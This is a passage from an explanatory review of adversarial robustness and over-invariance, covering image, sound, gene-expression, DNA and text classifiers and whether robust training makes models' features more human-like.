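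Lowering the perturbation budget to just under 1 removes the forced error near the input 1, but lets the model switch its prediction anywhere from about −4 to 0. Raising the budget to 5 makes the two balls overlap, so no model can meet both robustness requirements.

In photographs, the size of the change needed to alter an image's meaning also depends on the direction of the change. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, which took an l2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size was almost invisible. Any l2 ball around the original picture that contains the noisy goldfinch therefore also contains the pineapple.

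A better measure of distance would put each image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With the measure, one could classify every new image correctly by keeping one example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier could be used to define such a measure, with distance 0 between images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

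### From digits to photographs

Over-invariance is easy to demonstrate on MNIST because the perturbation budgets are large. An l∞ budget of 0.4 lets each pixel change by 102 of 255 brightness steps, enough to draw a visible grey stroke on a black background. That is about 25 times the 4/255 budget common on ImageNet, which allows an l2 change of only about 6, far less than it took to replace the goldfinch. Replacing a smaller object takes a smaller change, though, and a single edit can change the meaning of a text or graph.

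ImageNet networks are also much less robust than MNIST networks, and a network cannot be over-invariant to changes that alter its answer. Tramèr and colleagues expect over-invariance to appear on photographs once networks can withstand larger perturbations. They cite earlier work in which an l∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

Attacks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 may already be close to the point where they change the correct answer. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a robust accuracy of 73.7% at 8/255, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The team counted an image as still showing its original class if at least two of the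 four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, 7.3% of the whole test set, no longer showed their original class.

If people could correctly label all the attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues project that network accuracy will level off at about the same figure as networks and datasets grow. The human estimate is rough because it comes from three researchers who knew the project.

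These images show that the correct answer can change within 8/255, but they are not cases of over-invariance, because the network's answer changed too. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same "mistake", such as calling an altered horse a deer. The benchmark counts these answers as errors, so a network could score 100% only by becoming over-invariant. Measuring over-invariance directly would require a search for changes that alter people's answers but not the network's, whereas AutoAttack searches for changes that alter the network's answer.

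Such shared mistakes also give the optimistic view some support. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small perturbations computed from robust networks can change which object people see in a natural image, while those from ordinary networks do not. The robust networks must therefore respond to some of the features people use.

Robustly trained models can still ignore some changes that alter the correct answer. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) altered photographs as much as possible while preserving the response of a chosen unit in a network, then asked people to classify the results. The changes that an l2-trained ResNet-50 tolerated were still specific to that network, though l∞ training gave images that were easier to interpret. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies inputs that are far from natural images but still receive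 their original label with high confidence, and leaves open whether training with small perturbation budgets helps against them.

### Smaller budgets and cleaner tests

The simplest response is to choose a budget below ε*(x) for every input. A robust model then has no forced errors, and 4/255 probably meets this condition for most ImageNet photographs. However, the model may still behave in any way outside these smaller balls. Results from the MNIST networks trained with budgets below 0.1 also suggest that over-invariance can extend well beyond the training budget.

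Evaluators can instead keep the perturbation budget and remove the attacked images that no longer fit their labels. When Bartoldson and colleagues did this, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5%. Removing these images makes the score fairer but does not change the network. The group's preliminary results suggest that attacks used in training also create invalid images.

### Budgets that vary by input

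In the number-line example, giving each input its own budget solves the problem. With a budget of just under 1 at the input 1 and just under 5 at −5, a robust model has to switch its answer almost exactly at 0. But setting those budgets requires knowing where the correct answer changes, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

For photographs, contrast may be a rough guide to whether a perturbation changes the correct answer. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, found that attacks within a given budget often changed the apparent class of low-contrast CIFAR-10 images but left high-contrast ones recognisable. Doubling the training budget for all images from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.6% to 46.2%. They attribute the drop in ordinary accuracy to conflicting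 labels. For example, an altered frog may look partly like a deer but still be labelled a frog in training.

Addepalli and colleagues relaxed the labels instead of giving each image its own budget. For some strongly altered images, their method trains the network towards a mixture of its predictions on the original and on an even more altered version. For others, it uses a perceptual distance to limit the attack, so that the image should keep its class. A ResNet-18 trained this way scored 50.9% at 8/255, compared with 49.9% for the best existing method. At 16/255, against attacks that usually preserve the class, it scored 29.6%, compared with 27.2%.

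The gains are modest. Because the method uses the network's own answers instead of a person's, it may treat a change of background as a change of class. A perceptual distance taken from a trained classifier may have the same problem.

### Training on altered digits

A more direct remedy is to train the network on altered images with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues did this in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), using 500 MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues' program had altered and ten people had labelled. They tested the networks on 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand.

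| Training | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Robust accuracy, l∞, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial and altered digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of example together recovered more than half of the agreement lost to adversarial training, but it lowered robust accuracy by about 10 points. None of the methods improved on the ordinary network's 80%. With only 100 test digits, the difference between 67% and 71% could easily be due to chance.

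The labels had to come from people. When Rauter and colleagues instead used the labels of the original digits, agreement for the adversarially trained network fell to 28%, as expected, because training on those labels teaches a network to ignore the new strokes. They tested only one small network on digits, and collecting human labels for altered photographs would be much more expensive.

Their training was also unstable. After 923 rounds, the network trained on both kinds of example reached 87% robust accuracy and 76% agreement with people, better than its final scores. They suggest stopping training early, but choosing the stopping round by its test scores overstates how well the network would do on new digits.

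## Sound and gene expression: numerical inputs outside vision

Sound recordings and measurements of gene activity are lists of numbers, as images are, so researchers can use the same definition of adversarial training for all of them. But the meaning of a small distance differs between them. A change of one or two brightness steps is hard to see almost anywhere in a photograph. In other data, the same numerical change can be trivial in one place and large in another, and rescaling the numbers can alter which features are robust.

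### Distance between sounds

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure values, and two seconds of sound might contain 40,000 of them. If x is a pure tone that repeats 1,000 times a second, delaying it by half a millisecond puts each peak where there was a trough, which turns x into −x. The delayed tone sounds the same, but its l2 distance from the original is 2‖x‖, while silence is only ‖x‖ away.

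A cochleagram is a representation modelled on the inner ear that splits a sound into frequency bands and records each band's strength over time. The tone and its delayed copy have nearly the same cochleagram, while silence has a very different one. Some hearing models compute a cochleagram as a fixed first step, before the layers that learn, so an attacker can perturb either the waveform or the cochleagram.

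Small changes to a waveform can also be easy to hear. A faint hiss disappears under loud speech but stands out in a pause. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, acknowledge that norm-limited attacks that change a network's answer are often audible. The hiss doesn't change which word someone said, so the original label is still correct for training. But the argument for the optimistic view started from people's insensitivity to small changes, so it is weaker when people can hear the change.

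### How to make a model metamer

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested vision and hearing with model metamers, which are inputs built to match a natural input's activations inside a model.

To make one, they chose a photograph or a speech clip and a stage of the network, and recorded the activations A at that stage. They then started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent, for 24,000 steps, to minimise

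$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

where A′ is the list of activations that the altered noise produces. The network's weights stayed fixed. Once the activations match at one stage, they also match at every later stage, because the later stages receive nothing else.

Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its activations matched the original's better than those of any of a million random pairs of natural inputs matched each other. They then asked people to classify the metamers. If a network discards only information that people don't need for the task, people should still recognise the object or word, even if they can tell the metamer from the original.

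In the two-feature task, one classifier fails this test but passes a test of local robustness, and another does the reverse. The classifier with the largest robust margin gives (1, 4) and (−3, 5) the same score, because x₁ + 4x₂ equals 17 for both. The second input is therefore a metamer of the first, although its object belongs to the other class. For the object-only classifier, every metamer of (1, 4) has x₁ = 1 and belongs to the correct class, but its robust accuracy is zero at a budget of 1.5.

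### What people recognised

The image experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons. The listening experiments used 400 two-second speech clips. Participants typed the word they heard in the middle of the clip, choosing from 793 words. Guessing would give 6.25% accuracy on the images and about 0.1% on the words. Each experiment had about 20 participants.

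Feather and colleagues first tested ten vision networks and two hearing networks without adversarial training. People recognised metamers from the early stages, but their accuracy fell towards chance for the last stages. Many late-stage metamers looked or sounded like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for vision networks trained on pictures with altered textures, a change that makes networks rely more on shape. A network that prefers shape over texture can therefore still differ from people in other ways.

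They then tested adversarially trained networks and, as a control, networks trained on random perturbations of the same size. The table shows how many adversarially trained networks had metamers that people recognised significantly more often than the ordinary network's.

| Input perturbed in training | Networks with more recognisable metamers | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Image pixels | 5 of 5 | Above 0.85 |
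| Sound waveform | 4 of 5 | Above 0.33 in four, 0.015 in the fifth |
| Cochleagram | 4 of 4 | Above 0.84 |

The effect size is close to 1 when nearly all participants show the same difference, so it measures how consistent the improvement was rather than how many more metamers people recognised. Random perturbations did not give the same benefit in vision or hearing, so the improvement depends on perturbations chosen to mislead the network.

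Feather and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise only by making them smoother. They penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels when making metamers for an ordinary network. People recognised these metamers more often than the unpenalised ones, but less often than those of an adversarially trained network.

Even when networks were adversarially trained, people recognised their late-stage metamers less often than natural images or sounds, and many remained unrecognisable. The image scores also make the networks look somewhat better than they are, because a person can choose the right icon out of 16 from a severely distorted picture. This matters for feature alignment because people might choose "boat" for a metamer that shows only water.

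### What the cochleagram contributes

In both hearing architectures, training on cochleagram perturbations gave more recognisable metamers than training on waveform perturbations. The waveform-trained network that showed no significant gain in recognisability had an l2 budget of 1, but the same architecture showed a clear gain when trained with the same nominal budget on the cochleagram.

The cochleagram cannot explain the gain, because the ordinary networks also used one as their first stage. Random perturbations of the cochleagram helped less than adversarial ones. The gain probably arose because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that are small under the chosen distance, and a distance based on the ear is closer to how people hear. Someone had to supply that knowledge of hearing in advance, as with the perceptual distances for images.

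The comparison is not entirely fair, though. An l2 distance of 1 is in different units on a waveform and on a cochleagram, so one attack may have been stronger than the other. Feather and colleagues tested only a few perturbation sizes for each. Some perturbed cochleagrams may also not correspond to any possible sound, because neighbouring frequency bands overlap and their values cannot vary independently.

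### Robust networks with unrecognisable metamers

If robustness itself makes metamers recognisable, people should find the metamers of more robust networks easier to recognise. Feather and colleagues found that robustness correlated with people's recognition of final-stage metamers, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across 26 vision networks and 0.63 across 17 hearing networks. Both correlations came mainly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training.

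Across 25 adversarially trained vision networks, most of them from RobustBench, the correlation between a network's robustness and how well people recognised its metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. With so few networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Even so, the result shows that a network's robustness is a poor guide to whether people will recognise its metamers.

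A comparison of two versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier, gives clearer evidence. LowpassAlexNet smooths its internal maps each time before shrinking them. Shrinking keeps only some of the values, so without smoothing, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, an error called aliasing. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds random noise to their responses in training. Both networks were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet, by about the same amount, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's, mainly those from intermediate stages.

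Work by Dapello and colleagues on a similar pair of methods suggests how this can happen. They tracked how the ball of perturbed images around a photograph changed through the layers of several networks. In an adversarially trained network, the ball stayed small. In networks with noisy filters it grew, but the noise spread the responses to the original image so widely that they overlapped with the responses to perturbed images. The pattern was similar in auditory networks with noise added to the cochleagram. A network can therefore resist an attack because noise hides the perturbation, even if the network hasn't learned to ignore it.

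The search for metamers starts from noise, as the sampling of perceptual manifolds did, so it may also leave a fragile network's metamers closer to noise and exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not sample all metamers evenly, which could affect comparisons between networks. But every unrecognisable metamer is still a mismatch between the network and people. The two AlexNets were also about equally robust, so a difference in fragility probably doesn't explain why their metamers differed.

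A network could pass the test without using proper features. Recognisable metamers show that the network has kept the information people need, which is necessary for using that information but not sufficient. For example, a stage that copied its input unchanged would have perfectly recognisable metamers. A stage may also preserve both the bird and the lake while the classifier's answer depends almost entirely on the lake.

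Other networks also had low accuracy on the metamers that people could not recognise. For each stage of each network, Feather and colleagues compared people's accuracy with the average accuracy of the other networks on the same metamers, and found a rank correlation of at least 0.86 in both vision and hearing. The mismatch with people therefore seems to come largely from peculiarities of individual networks, as with the controversial images. Other networks recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often, so adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities.

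### Predicting the brain's response to sound

In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) also compared standard and robust hearing networks with the brain. They used functional MRI, which measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The standard network identifies spoken words against background noise, and the robust version was trained to resist l2 perturbations of up to 1 on the cochleagram. For each voxel in the auditory cortex, they fitted a weighted sum of one network layer's activations to predict the voxel's response.

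The two networks were about equally good at predicting brain responses in 30 people listening to natural sounds. Their predictions were also almost as similar to each other as those from one network fitted on two different sets of sounds. Responses to natural sounds therefore could not show which network was the better model of the brain. This may be why Feather and colleagues had found essentially no correlation between how well hearing networks predicted these responses and how recognisable the networks' metamers were.

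Skrill and colleagues then built a set of sounds on which the predictions differed. Let a_i and b_i be the standard and robust networks' predictions for voxel i across the whole set. They adjusted the sounds to minimise

$$\sum_i \left( \mathrm{cov}(a_i,b_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mathrm{var}(a_i)-V_i)^2 + (\mathrm{var}(b_i)-V_i)^2\right] \right)$$

where V_i is five times the variance predicted for natural sounds. The first term makes the two sets of predictions unrelated. The others make the predicted responses vary widely, so that the scanner can detect the differences. Some of the resulting sounds resembled speech, while others were warbling tones or clouds of noise.

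Six new people listened to these sounds and natural ones in the scanner. The networks again predicted the responses to natural sounds about equally well. On the synthesised sounds, the standard network's accuracy fell to near zero, while the robust network did slightly better than it had on natural sounds. This pattern held in nearly every voxel of the auditory cortex.

The design of the sounds did not guarantee this outcome. When two sets of predictions are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the brain's responses can sum to at most 1, so both networks could have reached a correlation of 0.7, or both could have failed. The result is therefore more informative than the match rates for controversial images, which had to average about 50%.

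The standard network was still at a disadvantage because, as with the controversial images, most of the audible structure may have come from changing the robust network's predictions. The standard network may therefore have failed in part because it is fragile to sounds computed partly from its own gradients. This fragility would not explain the robust network's success, which required the brain to respond to the new sounds as that network predicted.

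Six people are enough to detect such a large difference but too few to show how much it varies from person to person. The study also compared only one pair of networks, and the robust one was trained with cochleagram perturbations, so the result may not extend to training with waveform perturbations.

The same team reports a consistent result in a later paper, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (2026). The robust network predicted responses to the synthesised sounds substantially more accurately in every brain region tested. The brain's responses to natural and synthesised sounds also varied along a few shared dimensions, and the robust network reproduced this pattern. Stronger confirmation would require an independent group to repeat the experiment.

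Related work on vision also suggests that models can differ in ways that natural inputs do not reveal. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* reports that all the models it tested predicted brain responses to new photographs well, but their predictions changed sharply under perturbations of 3/255. The models' sensitivity to these attacks varied more (normalised variance 0.025) than their accuracy did (0.002). *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) studied brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and found that robust models, but not standard ones, respond to small changes along brain-like directions.

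These studies support the view that adversarial training makes a network's internal responses more like people's. Like the metamers, they provide weaker evidence about which features determine the network's answer, because the word classifier could still use a hum in the recording as a clue to the word.

### Known genes as a standard

People cannot judge by eye which cell type a list of gene measurements resembles, so researchers need another standard for which features a model should use. Simulated data can provide one.

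In *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) trained networks to identify cell types from single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in each cell. Their first simulated dataset had 2,700 cells, 1,200 genes and nine cell types, and an ordinary network classified 98.2% of the cells correctly. They attacked this network with PGD and the one-step sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, then retrained it on a mixture of original and attacked cells.

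There was no established perturbation budget for gene expression data, so Sadria and colleagues looked for one that fooled the network but kept the cell types apart in a two-dimensional plot. They settled on about 1 to 1.2 for the one-step attack. At 3.2, the structure of the plot broke down. Retraining raised accuracy under attack from as low as 30% to almost 100%. The higher figure would overstate the retrained network's robustness if the test attacks were generated using the original network.

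A budget of 1.2 is large if, as is usual, scaling gives each gene a standard deviation of 1. By comparison, the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about an eighth of a standard deviation. Scaling also determines which genes are robust. In raw counts, a change of five copies would barely affect a gene with thousands of copies per cell, but could erase the signal of a regulator with four copies.

After scaling, a gene's robustness depends on how specific it is to particular cell types. Suppose there are nine equally common cell types, and a gene is fully on in one and off in the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.31 times the gap between on and off, so an attacker has to move it by 1.59 standard deviations to reach the midpoint. A gene that is on in four of the nine types has to move by only 1.01. With an attack budget of 1.2 standard deviations, only the first gene is robust. Adversarial training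 should therefore favour genes that mark a single cell type, which are often the ones biologists look for.

Sadria and colleagues tested which genes the networks relied on by simulating data with 65 key genes chosen in advance. They used six explanation methods, including gradients and methods that fit a simple model around one prediction, to rank genes by their importance for a cell type. After adversarial training, the methods identified more of the key genes for most cell types. When the researchers combined the methods' top-20 gene lists by vote, the improvement appeared in almost all cell types.

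This is good evidence that adversarial training makes the explanations more accurate, but not necessarily that it changes which features the network uses. The ordinary network might already have relied on the same genes while noise in its gradients hid them. A direct test would shuffle the key genes' values between cells, as Shah and colleagues did with their artificial features.

The simulation also leaves out the hardest case for the optimistic view, a marker that is robust but spurious. For example, if a laboratory processed all its astrocytes, a type of brain cell, on one day, and the handling strongly activated a stress gene in them, that gene would be a marker of this kind. Testing whether adversarial training increases reliance on it would require adding a similar gene to the simulated data.

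The results on real cells are harder to interpret. Sadria and colleagues used data from 18,231 cells of 14 types in the developing mouse hippocampus, and listed the five highest-scoring genes for each type in an adversarially trained network. They report that 50 of the 59 genes are known to matter for that cell type or for neuron development in general. This is a loose standard, since many genes active in the brain would meet it. The highest-ranked genes for astrocytes include Gad2, better known as a marker of inhibitory neurons, so the network may have used the absence of Gad2 to rule those neurons out.

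Sadria and colleagues compared the network's genes with the genes that a standard statistical test identifies as differing between cell types. About half of the top 100 overlapped for astrocytes and about a third for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. Sadria and colleagues write that the test missed 50 of the 59 genes, but their table marks only 18 as missed. Neither comparison shows what adversarial training changed, because neither includes the corresponding list from an ordinary network.

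### DNA sequences

In the unpublished preprint *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics*, Koo, Qian and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion for networks that read DNA. They used synthetic sequences and explanation methods that score each letter's importance. Deeper networks were more accurate on new sequences, but their explanations recovered less meaningful biological patterns. Koo and colleagues propose robustness training as a remedy. As with the simulated cells, clearer explanations could come from different features or from less noisy gradients.

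The meaning of a small perturbation is also less clear for DNA. Networks usually read each position as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. An l∞ perturbation of 0.1 might turn an A into 0.9 of an A and 0.1 of a C, which no molecule contains. Replacing one letter with another is an l∞ distance of 1, so a ball of radius below 1 contains no real sequence except the original.

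A certificate for such a ball therefore does not cover even a single mutation. Raising the budget to 1 would include every sequence of the same length, because an l∞ attacker can change all positions at once. An l2 budget of 1.5 would allow one substitution but not two. Many single substitutions have no effect, but some disable the site where a protein binds. A network trained to keep its answer under all single substitutions would be wrong about those.

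## Text and language models: when small edits change meaning

Text, like DNA, consists of separate symbols, so a sentence can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Even the smallest possible edits can completely change its meaning. Adding "not" reverses a claim, and deleting two words from "The actor was paid by the judge" gives "The actor paid the judge", which swaps the payer and the recipient.

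Large edits can leave a text's meaning unchanged. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rephrase the request "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" as "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". The two requests share only four words, but the same answers are correct for both. If a budget counts changed words, it will usually allow a reversal of meaning long before it allows a full paraphrase. Over-invariance can therefore arise in text with a budget of one word, whereas on handwritten digits it needed a fairly large budget.

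### Substitutes for a small distance

Researchers who want to train a language model for local robustness have to choose another set of allowed changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym from a fixed list. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, built these lists from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors (lists of numbers) that are similar for words used in similar contexts. A word's synonyms were its nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (an angle of at most about 37 degrees between the vectors).

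The attacker may replace every word, so these sets are large. A 20-word sentence with five options for each word, including the original, has about 95 trillion variants. But every variant keeps the sentence's structure, so none of them adds a "not" or changes who did what to whom.

Synonym lists also contain mistakes. Chen and colleagues point out that "race" and "competition" are synonyms in some sentences but not in "the whole race of human kind". In earlier studies they cite, people judged that most synonym substitutions kept the meaning, so copying the original label is usually, but not always, safe.

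Another option is to add a small perturbation to the embeddings. Embeddings are ordinary numbers, so the trainer can use gradients, as with images. However, the perturbed numbers usually match no word, and words with similar embeddings can have different meanings. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) notes that embeddings tend to group countries together, even though replacing one country with another changes the meaning of most questions about them.

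Perturbations can also be applied deeper in the network, to its hidden activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that later layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form, so attacks there may trigger failures that are hard to find by searching through inputs. However, some activation patterns correspond to no possible input, and the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret. As with perceptual distances for images, the result also depends on what a trained model represents. If adding the word "not" barely changes the activations, training may teach the model to ignore the word.

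### Word overlap as a shortcut

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. If it does, the correct label is "entailment". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models often give this label because every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, they found 2,158 pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time when it applies.

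To find out whether models use the rule, McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS. It contains 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and the correct label is "entailment" for exactly half of them. The pairs cover three versions of the shortcut:

- **Lexical overlap:** the words match but may be in a different order, as in "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
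- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as in "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

The first two columns of figures below give the accuracy of BERT, a language model widely used at the time, after training on MNLI. The last column gives its accuracy after McCoy and colleagues retrained it with 30,000 extra pairs built from the same templates as HANS.

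| Shortcut | Entailment pairs | Non-entailment pairs | Non-entailment pairs, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% | 100% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% | 100% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% | 100% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, so testing on ordinary data had not revealed the problem. People recruited online found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well on entailment pairs (75%) and non-entailment pairs (77%). Sentence difficulty therefore does not explain why BERT failed on only one kind of pair.

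Robustness to synonyms is unlikely to remove this shortcut. Training on pairs in which "physician" replaces "doctor" in only one sentence could discourage a model from matching identical words. But the model could match words with similar meanings instead and still ignore their order. McCoy and colleagues also tested a model without access to word order, and it scored between 1% and 3% on the non-entailment pairs. Such a model could in principle give the same answer for every synonym variant of a sentence pair and still fail HANS.

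To test whether training a network to resist synonym swaps or embedding noise reduces its reliance on word overlap, researchers could run it on HANS before and after that training. Chen and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with synonym swaps, but they measured its response to word substitutions and did not report HANS scores, so it is unknown whether their training had this effect.

This kind of comparison would also need many training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes 100 copies of BERT trained on MNLI that differed only in the final classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. All scored close to 84% on MNLI's development set, but they varied widely in how well they generalised beyond it. If the comparison used only one network before training and one after, a change in the HANS score could easily be due to chance.

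### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues tested whether synonym training makes a model over-invariant. They call a model obstinate if it keeps its answer when the meaning changes, and fickle if it changes its answer when the meaning stays the same. In one of their examples, the premise is that employers are still driving, and the hypothesis is that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. BERT labelled the pair "entailment" with 99.3% confidence. When "employers" in the hypothesis was changed to "employee", its confidence in that label rose to 99.5%.

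They measured fickleness with synonym attacks, which could change any number of words, and obstinacy with antonym attacks, which could change only one. They also compared two kinds of robustness training. A2T searches for substitutions that mislead the model and trains on them. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms throughout training, much as randomized smoothing adds random noise to images. The table shows the results for BERT on MNLI. A lower attack success rate is better.

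| Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced (synonyms and antonyms) | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made BERT much less likely to change its prediction when an edit preserved the meaning of a text, but somewhat more likely to keep its prediction when an edit changed the meaning. This second effect was larger in RoBERTa, a similar model, where the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. It also appeared in BERT on three other datasets, although on one the rise was only about two percentage points.

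The trade-off does not always appear. A2T reduced synonym attack success by 15 points without making BERT more obstinate on MNLI, and on a dataset of paired questions it reduced antonym attack success from 44.9% to 36.3%. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negation instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on the paired questions but not on MNLI. Over-invariance therefore seems to depend on how the training enforces stability and how strongly, as it depended on the budget in the digit experiments.

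The success rate of antonym attacks also overstates the number of real errors, because an antonym does not always change the correct answer. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a premise says the weather is great and then suggests going out to have fun. Changing "great" to "bad" does not affect whether the premise implies outdoor activities. The rise in success rate after SAFER training is still informative, because the attack was the same before and after training.

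Balanced training, the method in the last row, tries to correct both errors. For each input x it creates a version x_f with synonyms and a version x_o with an antonym, and adds this term to the ordinary loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_f) + m - d(x, x_o)\big)$$

Here d is the distance between the model's representations of two inputs, and m is the margin by which the antonym version should be further away. If the synonym version is at distance 0.1, the antonym version is at 0.6, and the margin is 1, the term is 0.5. Training reduces it by pulling the synonym version closer and pushing the antonym version away.

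This reduced antonym attack success on BERT from 57.5% to 34.3%, but lost much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. The test may also overstate the method's benefit, because it uses the same kind of antonym substitution as the training. A model that changed its answer whenever a word was replaced with its antonym would get a perfect score for obstinacy, even if it also changed its answer in the weather example.

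### Questions that a passage cannot answer

Welbl and colleagues studied over-invariance in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question from a short passage or reports that the passage has no answer. One passage describes how the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo" after an attack. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. BERT gave the same answer with 99% probability when they replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer".

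To find such questions automatically, they replaced names with other names of the same type, such as one place with another, up to six times per question. They counted an altered question as a success only if the model gave its original answer with a higher probability than before. On SQuAD2.0, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions, they succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had answered. They checked 100 successful cases by hand and found that 84% were well-formed questions with a different answer or no answer.

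They then trained the model to respond "no answer" to altered questions. In one version they chose the alterations at random, and in the other they searched for those that misled the model.

| Training | Over-invariant on altered questions | F1 on answerable questions | F1 on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| Random alterations | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 |
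| Searched alterations | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 |

F1 measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. The overall score hardly changed, but the model trained on random alterations did worse on answerable questions and better on unanswerable ones. Part of its improvement could come from answering less often, rather than from interpreting the question more accurately.

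Another experiment makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT on passages with only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question. A model can answer such a question by picking the number and ignoring the rest of the question. They then tested the model on passages with several numbers, dates or people, where every question had an answer, so caution could not raise the score.

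Training on altered questions raised F1 from 63.1 to 66.6 for people, from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers. This is good evidence that the model relied less on the shortcut and more on the question. It still relied on the shortcut a great deal, because a model trained on passages without this bias scored 80.5 for numbers, and the new training closed only about a third of that gap.

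Training on altered questions also helped with a different kind of misleading text. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) introduced a test that adds a sentence to the passage resembling the question but not answering it. For example, if the question asks how Kenya curbs corruption, the added sentence is about Tanzania. Of 100 failures by one system, 75 involved a changed name and 33 an antonym. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that training on more varied sentences of this kind still left a model partly vulnerable to the antonyms. Welbl and colleagues did not train their models on added sentences, but training on altered questions raised BERT's F1 on this test from 66.0 to 70.3.

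### Counterfactual edits

The altered questions are a form of counterfactual data, in which an edit changes the correct answer but leaves most of the text unchanged. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton proposed in 2020 that people write such edits. Welbl and colleagues explain that the purpose is to prevent models from learning shallow rules that happen to work. If someone edits "a thriller with great acting" to "a thriller with dull acting" and changes the label from positive to negative, "thriller" appears with both labels and no longer predicts either.

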